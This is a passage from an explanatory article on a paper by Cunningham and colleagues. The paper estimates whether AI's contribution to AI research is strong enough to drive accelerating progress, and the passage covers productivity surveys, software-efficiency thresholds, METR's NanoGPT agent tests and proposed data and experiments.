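To estimate the actual increase, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the start of that period did not establish that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Spread over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point. The paper concludes that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

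The 9% figure looks too high. The authors consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research input. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour is a third of research input, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

Other features make the result look too low. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and if the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. The result depends just as much on the choice of productivity measure. Using the highest time savings factor in METR's transcripts, 11.6, instead of the surveyed factor of 4 would put the result almost exactly at the threshold. Logs that overstate the value of AI's work by a factor of three could therefore produce a false alarm.

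The threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. The next table shows the results of their calculation for several of those estimates, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research input needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
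| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The lower estimates mostly cover a model's initial training, while the estimates of 3.5 and 10 cover the whole development process. At tenfold a year, the paper's 9% would be above the threshold. Its conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends on a figure that the authors say outsiders can't estimate well for models since 2024.

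Even so, the authors think that how research input responds to AI capability is the hardest of the three terms to measure. In a note for METR, two of them also say that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship. They describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper suggests a way to estimate the uncertain term from spending. An older study implies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of an AI researcher. How much those copies matter depends on their share of research spending. If the figure is 35%, AI developers would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. If it is 16%, even the whole budget would barely be enough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of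 its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was therefore at most 1% at the start, but growth of that size is consistent with a final share of either 5% or 50%.

METR has also tested directly how much AI research effort achieves, by having agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns diminished much more slowly. The result comes from a single run of one agent, and it measures the benefit of spending more on the same model, not of using a better one. Still, it is one of the few measurements that compare research input with actual software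 improvement, and it doesn't require estimating how long any task takes a person.

### Data that would separate feedback from growing inputs

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI developers to publish data that would fill the gaps in their calculation. They want the training compute of models released since 2024, so that researchers can separate software improvements from larger training runs. They also ask developers to publish how their research spending is split between staff, data, experiments and running AI for research. For the most uncertain term in the calculation, they ask for direct evidence of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

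A cheap survey could help resolve the dispute over whether compute would limit a software-only singularity. Managers would estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, extra AI researchers would soon run short of compute. A more reliable but more expensive experiment would randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute.

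Outsiders need data on inputs as well as results, as a hypothetical example shows. Two AI developers train their models with equal amounts of compute, and the models' time horizons follow the same path.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in staff and experimental compute, first year | 3 times | 3 times |
| Growth in staff and experimental compute, second year | 6 times | None |
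| Improvement in software efficiency, first year | 3 times | 3 times |
| Improvement in software efficiency, second year | 4 times | 4 times |

Faster growth in staff and experimental compute can explain Developer X's faster progress without any feedback. At Developer Y, staff and experimental compute stopped growing, so progress should have slowed as improvements became harder to find. It didn't, so something else must have compensated. AI is the obvious candidate, but one lucky discovery could have had the same effect.

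To distinguish the two, Developer Y could randomly give half its research teams a new model and the other half a model that scores four points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with equal staff and experimental compute. At the end of the quarter, it would measure how much each team's changes reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If λ and β are both 0.5 and each index point adds 15% to research input, the teams with the newer model should make progress about 32% faster. A much smaller difference would suggest that feedback was below the threshold and that Developer Y's good year had another cause.

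The experiment would miss some of the benefit if teams copied each other's ideas, and a quarter may be too short for research that takes longer to produce results. Converting its result into a threshold would still require an estimate of β from several years of records. But it would measure the least certain link in the calculation, using real research and without asking anyone to work without AI. Developers would have to repeat it with new models, since the benefit of an extra index point has probably been rising.
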